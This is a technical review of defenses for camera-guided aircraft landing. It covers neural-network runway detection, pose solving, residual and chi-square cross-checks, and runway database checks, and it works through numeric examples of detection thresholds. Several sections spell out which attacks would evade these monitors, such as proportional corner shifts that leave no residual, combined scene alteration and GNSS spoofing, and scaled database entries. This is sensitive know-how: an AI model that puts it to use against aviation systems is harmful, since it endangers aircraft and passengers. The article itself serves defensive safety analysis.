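# Sensor fusion and plausibility cross-checks as defenses against attacked aircraft vision

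## How a camera guides an aircraft to a runway and what an attacker can change

Vision-based landing uses cameras and image-processing software to work out where an aircraft is relative to a runway during its approach. Automatic landings today depend on radio signals from ground equipment or satellites. The ground equipment is expensive, and many smaller airports lack it. A camera needs nothing installed at the airport, and it keeps working when someone jams satellite navigation. Most recent designs use neural networks, programs that learn from example images to find the runway in a picture.

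An attacker can mislead a camera-based landing system, for example by changing how the runway looks. One defense is a cross-check, which compares two sources and raises an alarm when they differ by more than their expected errors allow. A monitor can compare the camera's output with the runway's surveyed position, other navigation instruments, or the camera's earlier frames. How much protection this gives depends on which parts of the system the attacker can reach.

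### From image to guidance

The system has to find the aircraft's pose, which is its position (three coordinates) and orientation (three angles) relative to the runway. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages. First, a network finds the runway in the full image and puts a box around it. Software crops the image to that box, and a second stage locates the keypoints, which are runway features with known coordinates, typically the four corners. Finally, a solver calculates the pose from the keypoints using geometry, which needs no machine learning.

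The keypoints have to be very precise. Bougacha and colleagues use images that are 1,024 pixels wide and cover 60 degrees. At 6,000 m from the runway threshold, the farthest distance they consider, one pixel spans nearly 7 m, so a runway 45 m wide takes up fewer than seven pixels. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained networks that locate the runway corners with a mean error of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels in the cropped image and process 30 to 60 images per second on a consumer laptop. The networks also output an uncertainty for each corner, as a standard deviation in pixels.

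The solver works by trial and correction. It starts from a guessed pose, calculates where each corner would appear in the image from there, compares the result with the network's keypoints, and adjusts the guess until the mismatch is as small as it can make it. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, write this as

$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left\lVert \hat{y}_k - \mathrm{proj}(\xi_k \mid \beta) \right\rVert^2_{\Sigma_k^{-1}}$$

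where $\hat{\beta}$ is the estimated pose, $\xi_k$ the surveyed coordinates of keypoint $k$, $\hat{y}_k$ its position in the image according to the network, and $\Sigma_k$ the uncertainty of that position, so that doubtful keypoints count for less. The function proj is the camera model, which turns a point in the world into a pixel. Four corners give eight pixel coordinates for six unknowns. The two to spare allow a check, since a large remaining mismatch (the residual) suggests that at least one keypoint is wrong.

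To pass the pose to the flight controls, Kraïem, Cassaro and colleagues, in *A vision-based control solution for autonomous approach and landing of an airliner*, convert it into the two signals that an autopilot normally receives from the instrument landing system: the angular deviation from the runway centerline and the deviation from the descent path. Manufacturers can then keep autopilots that regulators have already certified. The lateral signal is essentially the angle whose tangent is the sideways offset divided by the distance along the runway axis, so an offset of 30 m at 3,000 m gives about 0.57 degrees. The autopilot steers to bring that angle to zero, so if the estimated pose is wrong by 30 m to one side, it will hold the aircraft 30 m off the true centerline while the signal reads zero. Kraïem and colleagues tested their design on a simulated Boeing 747 at Toulouse, using conventional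 image processing instead of a neural network. They also used sensor fusion, which blends several sources into one estimate, to combine the camera with inertial measurements.

### The other sources on an approach

The camera is one instrument among several. Any of the others can serve as a reference source, against which a monitor compares the camera's output:

- Inertial navigation tracks the aircraft's movement from measured accelerations and rotations.
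- Satellite navigation (GPS and similar systems, together called GNSS) calculates position from the timing of satellite signals.
- The instrument landing system, or ILS, sends two radio signals from beside the runway, one for alignment with the centerline and one for the angle of descent.
- The radar altimeter times radio waves reflected from the ground to give the height above it.
- The barometric altimeter derives altitude from air pressure.
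- The runway database holds the surveyed coordinates and dimensions of the runway.

Airliners already compare several of these continuously, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How aircraft land when pilots can't see the runway* explains. Designers choose where the camera fits in. *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications*, by Thys, Macabiau and colleagues, proposes running two navigation solutions side by side, one with GNSS and no camera, the other with a camera and no GNSS. The aircraft uses the GNSS solution until GNSS fails, then switches to the camera solution to keep guidance going through the outage. The two solutions share an inertial unit and a barometric altimeter, so they are not fully independent.

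### Four points of attack

An attacker can alter the scene in front of the aircraft, the light on its way to the lens, the radio signals, or the data stored on board.

The scene includes the runway surface, its markings and lights, and the ground around it. An attacker can alter it without access to the aircraft, and the change affects every camera pointed at it. The attacker can influence where the network places one or more keypoints, or whether it finds the runway at all. This control is coarse because the same physical change has to work both from several kilometers away and from a few hundred meters. But the attacker benefits from using a real object, because it moves through the picture as other real objects do, so successive frames will tend to agree.

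An attacker who interferes with the light can better control when the attack happens and which aircraft it affects. The crudest attack blinds the camera, leaving the aircraft with its other instruments. A subtler one would shift keypoints while keeping the image usable. This is harder to do against a moving lens but more dangerous if it succeeds, because the guidance then follows a false measurement. Poor illumination and reflections from the runway naturally produce milder versions of both effects. Thys and colleagues treat these as added noise in the measurement and leave large errors to a separate integrity monitor.

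Radio attacks affect the reference sources that the camera is checked against, without changing the image. Jamming blocks a signal, and spoofing replaces it with a false one. In *Vision-based Landing Guidance through Tracking and Orientation Estimation*, Ferreira, Pinto and colleagues give this vulnerability as one reason to use a camera. A cross-check may therefore raise an alarm because the reference is false, even though the camera is working correctly. If the attacker has also altered the image, the false reference may agree with it and there will be no alarm. Radio attacks can also affect the vision system directly. In the design by Kraïem and colleagues, the tracker that decides which part of the image to search is initialized from a single GPS measurement. A false position at that moment could start the search in the wrong place, although later corrections from the aircraft's estimated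 state and the detected centerline might fix the error.

Stored data is easy to overlook because the image and the network may both be sound. The solver assumes that the surveyed coordinates are correct. If someone enlarged the runway in the database by 10 percent in every dimension, an aircraft 100 m above the runway would calculate a height of 110 m, because the larger runway would produce exactly the same image from 10 percent farther away and 10 percent higher up. The keypoints would still fit perfectly. Databases also contain accidental errors. Bougacha and colleagues found that an open worldwide database of runway corners was typically off by a few meters, and by more at some runways after repainting. An intruder who can write to the aircraft's computers might also alter the camera calibration, the network's weights, or the digital image before the network processes it.

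### Faults and attacks

Most proposals for monitoring a camera borrow from aviation's well-developed methods for handling equipment that fails by accident. In an attack, unlike an accidental failure, someone chooses the size and timing of the error, within the limits of what they can reach and what they know about the system.

Choosing the timing alone gives an attacker a large advantage. Thys and colleagues assume that a precision approach lasts about 150 seconds, and the standard requirement for uninterrupted guidance covers only the last 15. A random interruption during the approach has a one in ten chance of falling in that window, but an attacker who can interrupt the guidance at will can place it there every time. The size of the error matters just as much, since an attacker will look for one large enough to endanger the aircraft but too small to set off the alarm.

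The usual calculations barely account for deliberate attacks. Thys and colleagues assume that optical sensor failures are random and statistically independent, which is reasonable for a lens defect or a failed imaging element. Bruvik and colleagues calculate a bound on the pose error that is meant to hold even when a fault goes undetected, but they point out that the bound is infinite if the fault can take any form. This is because some combinations of keypoint errors look exactly like a different pose, so the solver accepts them without any sign of a fault. To get a finite bound, the method has to assume a fixed list of faults with a probability for each. An attacker may cause faults that aren't on the list, and it is hard to assign a probability to a deliberate act.

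### Where vision-based landing stands in late 2026

Camera-guided landing has worked in flight tests. In 2019 a modified Diamond DA42 landed itself at Wiener Neustadt in Austria as part of the German project C2Land. According to *'Eyes' for the autopilot* (2019), its software compared the camera data with GPS because a receiver cannot always detect a disturbed satellite signal. This comparison is a cross-check, though its stated purpose was to handle measurement errors such as those the atmosphere causes. More recently, a Daedalean representative told the magazine Vertical that the company had flown a 70-nautical-mile circuit in a Bell OH-58 helicopter without any satellite signal and finished it with optical landing guidance. The US Navy has landed a drone by camera on a moving ship and considers the software ready for operational testing, according to Eurasia Review's *US Navy Demonstrates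 Successful Drone Ship Landing Without GPS*.

Airbus has run a series of research projects on the subject since 2018. In June, it presented its Vision Landing Application as an additional and independent source of position, and called the technology "still in the research phase and far from commercial certification" (Airbus, 2026). Its latest demonstrator, Optimate, was to end with an automated gate-to-gate flight on an A350 test aircraft. *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign* (Comoglio, 2026) reported in October that the project had concluded with 500 hours on the tarmac, which does not establish whether the flight took place.

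No regulator is publicly known to have certified a neural network to land an aircraft by camera. The product closest to approval, Daedalean's PilotEye, uses a camera and a neural network to detect other aircraft and does not guide landings. AIN (2025) reported that the US and European regulators, the FAA and EASA, had completed two of four audits and that the company expected certification by the end of that year. In October 2025 AOPA, the US pilots' association, still described PilotEye as going through the process. For landing, Daedalean points to a 140-page report that the FAA published in 2022 after a joint project, including flight tests, that assessed camera guidance as a backup for other navigation systems. Destinus has since bought Daedalean (Destinus, 2026).

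### What researchers have tested

A limited literature search in October 2026 found no published test of a cross-check against a deliberate attack on an approach camera, and no published trial of scene or light attacks on such cameras. Manufacturers or armed forces may have unreleased results.

Valentin and colleagues' monitor checks whether the predicted corners fit the known shape of the runway. They tested it by shifting the far end of the runway by 184 m in their network's predictions, to imitate a mistake the network sometimes makes. The monitor clearly separated the shifted predictions from the normal ones. This is good evidence that it catches that particular mistake, but rather weak evidence that it would catch an attack, because an attacker would have no reason to choose an error so large and so badly matched to the runway's shape. They note that when the pixel errors of all the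 keypoints are perfectly correlated, the fit can be perfect and the monitor cannot detect the error. They also cropped the images in advance so that each contained the whole runway, so the test assumed that the first stage of the chain had worked.

They ran it on LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), an open collection of runway images that much of this research relies on. Mélanie Ducoffe and colleagues introduced it in *LARD* (2023). Ferreira and colleagues count 14,433 synthetic training images in the first version, and a test set of 2,212 synthetic images and only 103 photographs from real landings. The second version, from Bougacha and colleagues, has about 110,000 images of runways at major airports, drawn from three virtual globes and two flight simulators. A detector trained only on images from the X-Plane simulator did well on X-Plane images and poorly on the rest, so results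 on synthetic images do not always carry over even to other synthetic images. The second version assumes optimal weather, and its generator varies the aircraft's position and attitude but makes no hostile changes to the runway.

Other work covers parts of the problem. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024) aims to make the runway detector itself more robust to adversarial attacks, but does not compare it with a second source. *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues, 2023) uses a search tool to look for conditions under which a simulated camera-guided Beechcraft Baron breaks its landing specifications. Unlike random testing, such a search deliberately looks for bad cases, but the simulation did not include an attacker. A newer simulator, *PASS* (2026), supplies stereo images with the aircraft's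 exact trajectory and the runway's exact geometry, and leaves the design of the monitor to its users. Researchers could use it to measure how far a manipulated image moves the estimated pose before a given cross-check responds.

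## Comparing two measurements: what a cross-check can and cannot detect

The simplest cross-check compares measurements of one quantity from two sources, such as the aircraft's sideways offset from the runway centerline. The vision system calculates the offset from the image. The monitor calculates it from the position reported by a satellite receiver and the surveyed coordinates of the centerline. Both figures contain errors, so they almost never agree exactly, and the designer has to decide how large a difference the monitor should tolerate.

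### The residual and the threshold

A residual is the difference between a measurement and the value that the current estimate predicts for it. With two sources, the monitor can use the satellite offset $y_s$ as the prediction and subtract it from the camera offset $y_c$:

$$r = y_c - y_s, \qquad \sigma_r = \sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_s^2}$$

Here $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_s$ are the standard deviations of the camera and satellite errors, and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of their difference if the two errors are independent. The true offset cancels in the subtraction, so the monitor doesn't need the aircraft's true position. But an error common to both sources also cancels. If both are wrong by 30 m in the same direction, $r$ is the same as if both were right.

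The monitor raises an alarm when $r$ exceeds a threshold $T$ in either direction. A false alarm occurs when ordinary errors happen to add up to more than $T$, and a missed detection occurs when something is wrong but $r$ stays below it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms and increases missed detections. Designers usually fix the false-alarm rate first. For errors that follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, this gives

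$$T = k_{FA}\,\sigma_r, \qquad b = (k_{FA} + k_{MD})\,\sigma_r$$

where $k_{FA}$ and $k_{MD}$ are the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to the permitted rates of false alarms and missed detections, and $b$ is the smallest constant error, or bias, that the test catches at the required rate.

The permitted rates come from the safety budget of the whole approach. A false alarm can force the crew to abandon a good approach, so it counts against continuity, the requirement for uninterrupted guidance. Thys and colleagues accept losing 3 percent of camera-based approaches to false alarms, on top of the 5 percent they expect to lose to weather. At one test per second for 150 seconds, a 3 percent loss corresponds to 2 false alarms per 10,000 tests.

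To set the allowed probability of a missed detection, they start with a risk of $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per approach for the camera solution and subtract $4 \times 10^{-8}$ for large errors that occur without a fault. Dividing the remaining $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$ by an assumed fault rate of $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$ gives 1 in 1,000. (Their article prints the remainder as $1.6 \times 10^{-8}$, which is inconsistent with the total.) The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) lists the equivalent detection probability, 0.999, among the criteria that the FAA then used for satellite navigation. A missed-detection probability of 1 in 1,000 meets the risk limit only if faults are rare, and that assumption does not hold on an approach that someone is attacking.

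### A worked example

Suppose the camera's lateral error has a standard deviation of 2 m and the satellite receiver's 1.5 m. Their difference then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4 + 2.25} = 2.5$ m. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, counting both directions, corresponds to 4.42 standard deviations and puts the threshold at about 11 m. The check catches a bias at least 99.9 percent of the time only if the bias exceeds the threshold by 3.09 standard deviations or more, which requires a bias of about 19 m.

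The simplest form of sensor fusion blends the two sources, weighting each in inverse proportion to its variance. The camera's weight is $2.25/(4 + 2.25) = 0.36$, so 36 percent of any camera bias passes into the blended position. The table shows the chance of an alarm in one comparison and how far the blended position moves.

| Camera bias | Chance of an alarm | Shift of the blended position |
|---|---|---|
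| 5 m | 0.8% | 1.8 m |
| 8 m | 11% | 2.9 m |
| 11 m | 49% | 4.0 m |
| 15 m | 94% | 5.4 m |
| 19 m | 99.9% | 6.8 m |

Blending therefore reduces the effect of an attack on the camera even when there is no alarm. It protects less against satellite spoofing, because the satellite receiver has the larger weight and 64 percent of its bias carries into the blended estimate.

On a runway 45 m wide, the edge is 22.5 m from the centerline. If the aircraft steers by the camera alone, the monitor will almost certainly detect a bias large enough to put the middle of the aircraft over the edge. But if the outer wheels are 5 m from the aircraft's own centerline, they leave the pavement at an offset of 17.5 m, and the monitor misses a bias of that size about once in 200 comparisons.

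Staying on the pavement is also a lenient standard. *Integrity of Visual Navigation* (Zhu, Joerger and Günther, 2022) puts the alert limit for landing, the largest navigation error tolerable for the operation, at around ten meters. This test raises an alarm for a 10 m bias only about a third of the time. To catch that bias 99.9 percent of the time at the same false-alarm rate, $\sigma_r$ would have to be 1.33 m or less. The satellite error alone exceeds that, so even a perfect camera would not be enough. Raising the false-alarm rate twentyfold, to 2 in 10,000, lowers the detectable bias only from 19 m to 17 m.

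The camera figure of 2 m is realistic close to the runway. *Optical Navigation Sensor for Runway Relative Positioning of Aircraft during Final Approach* reports a lateral error of about 2 m at 100 m from the threshold, in drone flights at Septfonds, France, where the team had laid white panels over the faded markings. The errors were larger farther out and included a bias that changed with distance. The formulas above assume that errors average zero, and a constant bias of 2 m would raise the false-alarm rate in the example from 1 to about 15 in 100,000.

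The Gaussian assumption may be a bigger problem. Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026), in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, measured the errors of networks that locate keypoints on people in photographs. Large errors were more common than a Gaussian distribution predicts, and the heavier-tailed Student-t distribution fitted better. They also applied their method to runway keypoints, but their detailed error measurements are for people. As an illustration, suppose the difference between the two measurements followed a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom and a standard deviation of 2.5 m. Ordinary errors would then cross the 11 m threshold about once in 430 comparisons. Restoring the rate of 1 in 100,000 would take a threshold of about 35 m, more than half the runway's width. A designer therefore needs good data on rare, large errors before trusting a threshold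 this far from the average.

### Testing several measurements together

With more than two measurements, the monitor can first find the estimate that fits them all best, and then add up the squared residuals, each divided by its variance:

$$q^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{r_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

If the errors are independent and Gaussian and nothing is faulty, $q^2$ follows a chi-square distribution with $n - m$ degrees of freedom, where $n$ is the number of measurements and $m$ the number of unknowns. Fitting the unknowns uses up $m$ measurements' worth of information, and only the surplus can reveal a conflict. The monitor raises an alarm when $q^2$ exceeds a threshold, which is set so that ordinary errors exceed it at the permitted false-alarm rate.

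Two measurements of one offset leave one degree of freedom, and $q^2$ is then $r^2/\sigma_r^2$. The threshold of 19.5 is the square of 4.42, so the test is the same as before. Valentin and colleagues apply the $q^2$ test to four runway corners, which leave two degrees of freedom.

A fault shifts $q^2$ toward larger values. Bruvik and colleagues describe the size of the shift with $\lambda$, the part of the fault that the fit cannot absorb, measured in standard deviations. For two sources, $\lambda$ is the bias divided by $\sigma_r$.

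### Finding the faulty source

When two sources disagree by 20 m, a monitor can detect that something is wrong but not which source is at fault. The residual is the same size whether the camera estimate is 20 m off to one side or the satellite position is 20 m off to the other. Knowing that one source is normally more precise doesn't identify the faulty one, because precision describes only a source's ordinary errors, and those don't explain a 20 m difference.

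A third source can show which of two conflicting measurements is wrong. Suppose the instrument landing system also gives a lateral offset, with a standard deviation of 2 m. The camera puts the aircraft 20 m right of the centerline, the satellite receiver puts it on the centerline, and the landing system puts it 1 m right. The combined test gives $q^2 = 71$, above the threshold of 23 for two degrees of freedom. Joerger and Pervan (2016), in *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM*, describe the next step, exclusion. The monitor leaves out one candidate at a time and tests whether the remaining measurements agree. The satellite receiver and the landing system agree to within 1 m, but both pairs that include the camera fail the test, so the monitor excludes the camera and continues with the other two.

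The third source helps much less with detection. The smallest camera bias that the combined test catches 99.9 percent of the time falls only from about 19 m to 18 m.

Exclusion can also remove the wrong sensor. If the camera reads 12 m and the other two read zero, the combined test gives $q^2 = 26$ and raises an alarm. Leaving out the camera resolves the conflict, but so does leaving out the satellite receiver, because the camera and the landing system are both imprecise enough for a 12 m difference to pass the test. In the procedure that Joerger and Pervan describe, the monitor may then exclude either one. If it drops the satellite receiver, the average of the other two is 6 m off, whereas the blend of all three was off by about 3 m. This illustrates the central tradeoff in their paper, that exclusion allows approaches to continue when an alarm would otherwise end them but increases the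 risk of undetected error.

The same counting applies to satellite navigation, where receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) uses surplus satellite measurements to find faulty ones. A receiver must solve for four unknowns, three for position and one for its clock error, so it needs four satellites to calculate a position, five to detect a single fault and six to exclude it. According to slides by the Federal Aviation Administration (2009), a barometric altimeter can replace one of the satellites needed to detect or exclude a fault, so the surplus measurement can come from a different kind of instrument.

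These counts assume one fault at a time. *Robust GPS-Vision Localization via Integrity-Driven Landmark Attention* (2022) points out that satellite and camera measurements can both contain several faults, and that testing every combination soon becomes impractical. It counts 30 factorial combinations for 30 measurements, which is an overcount. Each measurement is either faulty or sound, so there are $2^{30}$ combinations, or about a billion, which is still far too many for an aircraft to test every second.

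### Does a cross-check stop the attack?

The claim that a cross-check stops an attack on the camera depends on four premises:

1. A reference source is available at the moment of the attack.
2. The attacker has not corrupted it.
3. Any bias large enough to cause harm is also large enough to raise the alarm.
4. After the alarm, the aircraft can still do something safe.

The reference measurement may be unavailable when it is needed, because designers often add the camera for situations in which the reference is missing. Watanabe, Manecy and colleagues designed the system in *Vision-integrated navigation system for aircraft final approach* to continue an approach when satellite navigation or the instrument landing system degrades or fails. Suppose an aircraft has the dual system of Thys and colleagues, and an attacker alters the runway markings and then jams the satellite signal. The aircraft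 begins to rely on the camera just as it loses the satellite position that could have exposed the false markings. The designer could require the aircraft to abandon the approach whenever the reference disappears, but this would defeat much of the purpose of installing the camera, and an attacker could then prevent landings by jamming alone.

Whether the reference is uncorrupted depends on what the attacker can reach. Someone who can only repaint a runway cannot change the satellite position, so comparing against it makes the attack harder. Someone who can also spoof the satellite signal can shift both offsets by 15 m in the same direction, which keeps the residual near zero. The two sources may also depend on each other. *Vision-Aided RAIM* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) uses a camera to check GPS, but first uses GPS to calibrate the camera and remove its constant errors. This improved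 fault detection in the paper's simulations. But if the GPS position had a steady false offset during calibration, the procedure could treat that offset as a camera error and build it into the correction, and the two positions would then agree even though both were wrong.

Designers can check the third premise by calculation, and the result depends on the runway's width. In the worked example, the premise nearly holds for a runway 45 m wide. The runway at Wiener Neustadt is 23 m wide, so a bias of 11.5 m would put the middle of the aircraft over the edge, and the same test would miss that bias more than 40 percent of the time. Vertical errors are more dangerous. Airliners typically cross the runway threshold about 15 m up. If the vertical errors had the same spread as the lateral ones, the test would miss a 15 m vertical bias about 6 percent of the time, and an aircraft following that bias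 downward would reach the ground at or before the threshold. Repeating the test on successive frames can catch smaller biases, but it takes longer.

The last premise depends on who or what can take over. Thys and colleagues use estimates that the flight crew reduces the risk from an interruption of guidance by a factor of 2,000, because pilots can often finish the last seconds by eye. For misleading guidance, the factor is only seven. An alarm turns misleading guidance into an interruption, so it helps greatly when a crew has a clear view of the runway. In fog, or on a drone with no pilot, nobody may be able to finish the landing by eye, and the aircraft then has to climb away while it still has enough height and a navigation source it can trust. An attacker who only wants to close the airport could even trigger the alarm deliberately, by making the bias so large that every arriving aircraft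 detects it and goes around.

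## Checking the detected runway against the surveyed one

The aircraft carries the runway's surveyed coordinates on board, and the vision system already needs them to calculate the pose. A monitor can therefore check whether the corners detected in each image could belong to a runway of the known size and shape, without relying on an outside signal that could be jammed. However, many wrong sets of corners also pass this check because they match the same runway seen from a different position.

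### How the check works

Valentin and colleagues adapted the check from the RAIM method for satellite receivers. For each image, the software goes through six steps:

1. It reads the surveyed coordinates of the corners from the database, and the pixel position and uncertainty of each corner from the network.
2. It fits a pose to the detected corners.
3. It projects the surveyed corners back into the image from that pose.
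4. It subtracts the detected positions from the projected ones, which gives the residuals.
5. It combines the residuals into $q^2$, the test statistic described earlier.
6. It rejects the image if $q^2$ exceeds the threshold, which is 23 for four corners and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000.

The last step of their algorithm, as printed, appears to be reversed. It calculates the probability density at $q^2$ and rejects the image when the density is *above* a threshold. With four corners, the density is highest for small residuals, so this rule would reject good images and keep bad ones. The text of the paper describes the opposite rule, and in the 2026 follow-up, Bruvik and colleagues reject an image when the residual is larger than the threshold. Density is also the wrong quantity with more than four keypoints, because it then falls for very small residuals too. Even with the inequality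 reversed, the monitor would reject unusually good fits.

### The test on runway images

Valentin and colleagues trained their networks on 10,093 images from the LARD collection and evaluated them on another 1,261. They cropped each image from about 3,000 by 2,000 pixels to a 224-by-224-pixel square around the runway, first shrinking any image in which the runway was too large to fit. For each runway corner, the network produces a coarse map of likely positions and takes their weighted average, which can fall between the cells of the map. With this method, the networks had mean errors below one pixel, compared with 1.5 to 10.6 pixels when the same networks used a conventional output layer.

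The check depends just as much on the uncertainties that the network reports. These were typically about one pixel and slightly too small, and the paper suggests enlarging them by about 20 percent for safety-critical use. If the real errors are 20 percent larger than the monitor is designed for, the false-alarm rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 3,000.

The errors may also be larger on a runway that was not in the training images. Valentin and colleagues split the images at random, so views of the same runway could appear in both the training and evaluation sets. Bougacha and colleagues split the second version of LARD by airport to prevent this.

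In the test described earlier, Valentin and colleagues imitated a prediction that places the runway's far end 184 m too close by moving the stored far corners 184 m back, without changing the predictions themselves. This creates the same conflict between the two, but it means the clear separation they found is as much evidence about a faulty database as about a faulty network.

### Corner shifts that leave no residual

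Some corner errors put the corners exactly where a different pose would, so the solver returns that pose with no residual. An example from Bruvik and colleagues is useful for working out what an attacker would have to do to produce such errors.

In the example, the camera is 1 km before the threshold of a runway 3 km long and 50 m wide, at a height of 150 m. It has a 25 mm lens and pixels of 3.4 micrometers, so its focal length is $f = 25\ \text{mm} / 3.4\ \mu\text{m} \approx 7{,}353$ pixels. If the camera moves sideways by $\Delta x$ without turning, a point at distance $Z$ moves in the image by

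$$\Delta u = \frac{f\,\Delta x}{Z}$$

For a sideways movement of 10 m, this gives a shift of 74 pixels at the near corners, 1,000 m away, and 18 pixels at the far corners, 4,000 m away. An attacker who shifts the detected corners by these amounts creates the exact view from 10 m to the side, so the solver finds a perfect fit there and the monitor has nothing to detect.

These shifts are much too large to pass for the network's normal error of about one pixel. The attack works because the four errors are in the right proportion. Someone altering the digital image would have to keep adjusting that proportion as the aircraft approaches. At 500 m from the threshold, the same false offset requires shifts of 147 pixels at the near corners and 21 at the far ones. A false runway outline on the ground, 10 m to one side of the real one, produces the correct shifts at every distance without adjustment.

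If all four corners instead move by the same 74 pixels, the solver fits the shift as a turn of the camera. The estimated yaw, or heading relative to the runway, is wrong by 0.57 degrees, while the estimated position stays almost exactly right. Valentin and colleagues concede that such perfectly correlated pixel errors cannot be detected. A tampered camera mount or a false calibration could shift the corners this way.

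Because only two measurements are redundant, only two kinds of corner movement always produce a mismatch. When the runway is seen head-on, the check requires the width of the far end relative to the near end to fit the runway's length, and the tilt of both ends to fit a single bank angle. It hardly restricts where either end lies in the image. The table gives several changes to the corners in this example, the resulting pose error, and the remaining mismatch $q$, assuming a standard deviation of one pixel in each coordinate. The alarm threshold for $q$ is 4.8, the square root of 23.

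| Change in the detected corners | Error in the estimated pose | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| All four move 74 pixels sideways | Yaw wrong by 0.57° | Almost none |
| Near corners move 74 pixels sideways, far corners 18 | 10 m to the side | None |
| Near corners move 55 pixels sideways, far corners stay | 10 m to the side, yaw wrong by 0.14° | Almost none |
| Near corners move 74 pixels down, far corners 18 | 10 m too high | None |
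| One near corner moves 74 pixels inward | 250 m too far away, a third too high, 9 m to the side | 3.8 |
| Far end appears 184 m too close | About 2 m too low | 3.1 |

The fifth row matters for accidents as well as attacks. This check should be best at finding an error at a single corner, yet with ordinary noise, this one would exceed the threshold only about one time in five. The solver estimates distance mostly from the width of the runway's near end, so when that width is wrong, it shifts its estimate of the aircraft's position to match.

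The last row shows the error that Valentin and colleagues used in their test. In this geometry, the monitor would raise an alarm about 6 percent of the time, so their clear separation on LARD images does not carry over to every camera, runway and distance. Halving the pixel errors would raise the alarm rate to more than 90 percent. But missing this error does little harm, since it moves the estimated height by only about 2 m. The check is more sensitive to errors in the far corners than in the near ones, even though the near corners affect the estimated position more.

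### Adding the inertial attitude

An inertial unit measures the aircraft's attitude without using the image. If the monitor uses that measurement, the solver has only three unknowns and five spare measurements, and a turn can no longer account for a uniform shift. The solver's best fit to the 74-pixel shift moves the aircraft about 12 m sideways and leaves errors of 13 pixels at the near corners and 52 at the far ones, far above any reasonable threshold. The single misplaced near corner also becomes easy to detect. Bruvik and colleagues find that knowing the attitude shrinks their bounds on position error about tenfold.

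This does not help against the pattern of 74 and 18 pixels. That pattern involves no false rotation, so the inertial attitude agrees with the false pose as well as with the true one.

The pattern in the third row, where only the near end moves, falls in between. It requires a false yaw of 0.14 degrees, which the monitor can detect only if the combined error in the inertial heading, the camera's mounting angle and the runway's surveyed bearing is smaller than that. One pixel in this camera covers less than 0.008 degrees, so a monitor that required the heading to match to the nearest pixel would raise constant false alarms. The designer therefore has to allow for heading errors, and any allowance lets some shift of the near end go undetected.

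### Comparing the rest of the scene

A monitor can also compare the whole camera image with a stored photograph or a computer-drawn scene, as in synthetic vision, the cockpit displays that draw terrain and runways from a database. An attacker who repaints a runway probably leaves the nearby buildings unchanged. If the estimated pose is 10 m too far to one side, a building 1,500 m away will appear 49 pixels from its position in the drawn scene. The comparison can therefore reveal a false offset that the four runway corners cannot, provided that the stored building positions are accurate to a few meters.

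*Airport Approach Assistance System and Method* (2022), a US patent application, describes a version of its system meant to confirm that the aircraft is approaching the right runway. The controller fetches a stored aerial or computer-generated image of the runway selected in the flight management system, and transforms either that image or the camera image so that both show the same viewpoint. It searches the camera image for a long rectangle with strong contrast at its edges, crops the image to that rectangle plus a margin (for example, 50 m on each side), and compares the result with the stored image. It can also compare nearby buildings to help distinguish similar runways. If the images do not match, the controller warns the pilots or air traffic control, and in one variant it can set up an automatic go-around.

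The design needs the aircraft's position and attitude from the avionics to match the two viewpoints, so it compares the camera with the navigation system as well as with the stored image. This makes it more useful for catching a wrong runway, but a false position could cause a mismatch even when the camera is correct.

The main practical difficulty is that the same place looks different at different times. *Machine Vision for Runway ID*, a set of slides on matching cockpit video to stored images, concludes that the method is feasible in clear weather if the database has imagery from the same time of day. Matching became less reliable in poor weather. Unexpectedly, visible-light images could be matched with short-wave infrared ones. A drawn scene can reproduce the position of the sun, but fog hides the surroundings when the crew most needs help.

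Another option is to have the camera measure something other than the runway. *Cross-checking Localization During Aircraft Terminal Operations* (Sherback, Rose and colleagues, 2020), a patent application by the US company Reliable Robotics, proposes that an aircraft below a set altitude or close to the airport should use a camera or radar to check its position against a structure on the ground. The result updates the aircraft's protection levels, and the flight computer adjusts its instructions accordingly. The claims also cover encrypted radio broadcasts from the ground, including one that the ground station sends only after receiving a code from the aircraft. That exchange could make signals harder to forge or replay. A passive structure has no such protection, and someone able to alter the runway might also be able to move or copy the structure. Neither patent application shows how often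 its design would detect an attack.

### Errors in the runway database

Every version of the check assumes that the stored data describe the runway as it is today. Thys and colleagues plan to take the coordinates from the Aeronautical Information Publication, each country's official record of its airports. The open database that Bougacha and colleagues started from was too inaccurate even for labeling images. To correct it, they pointed a virtual camera straight down at each threshold, trained a detector to find the painted stripes there, and used its output to calculate the coordinates of the corners. They had to repeat this for each source of imagery because the same runway's position differed slightly between sources.

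The effect of a database error depends on its form. If all four stored corners are 3 m too far to the left, the vision system still calculates the correct pose relative to the runway, because it measures from the runway in the camera image. But the monitor calculates the satellite offset by subtracting the stored coordinates from the receiver's position on the earth, so that offset is wrong by 3 m. A cross-check between the two may then flag a working camera as faulty.

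Errors in the stored dimensions directly affect the camera-based estimate. If someone changed the width in the example from 50 to 55 m but not the length, the calculated height would be about 13 percent too high, and the corner check would raise an alarm only about half the time. Increasing the length in proportion, as in the earlier database example, would remove the mismatch.

A digital signature can show that nobody has altered the file since its publisher signed it, but not that the survey was right or that nobody has repainted the runway since. *PASS* lets users measure how a monitor responds to such errors by changing the stored runway but not the rendered scene, which creates a database fault of known size. They can also measure false alarms by changing both together, which creates a different but valid runway.

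### Wrong runways, taxiways and altered markings

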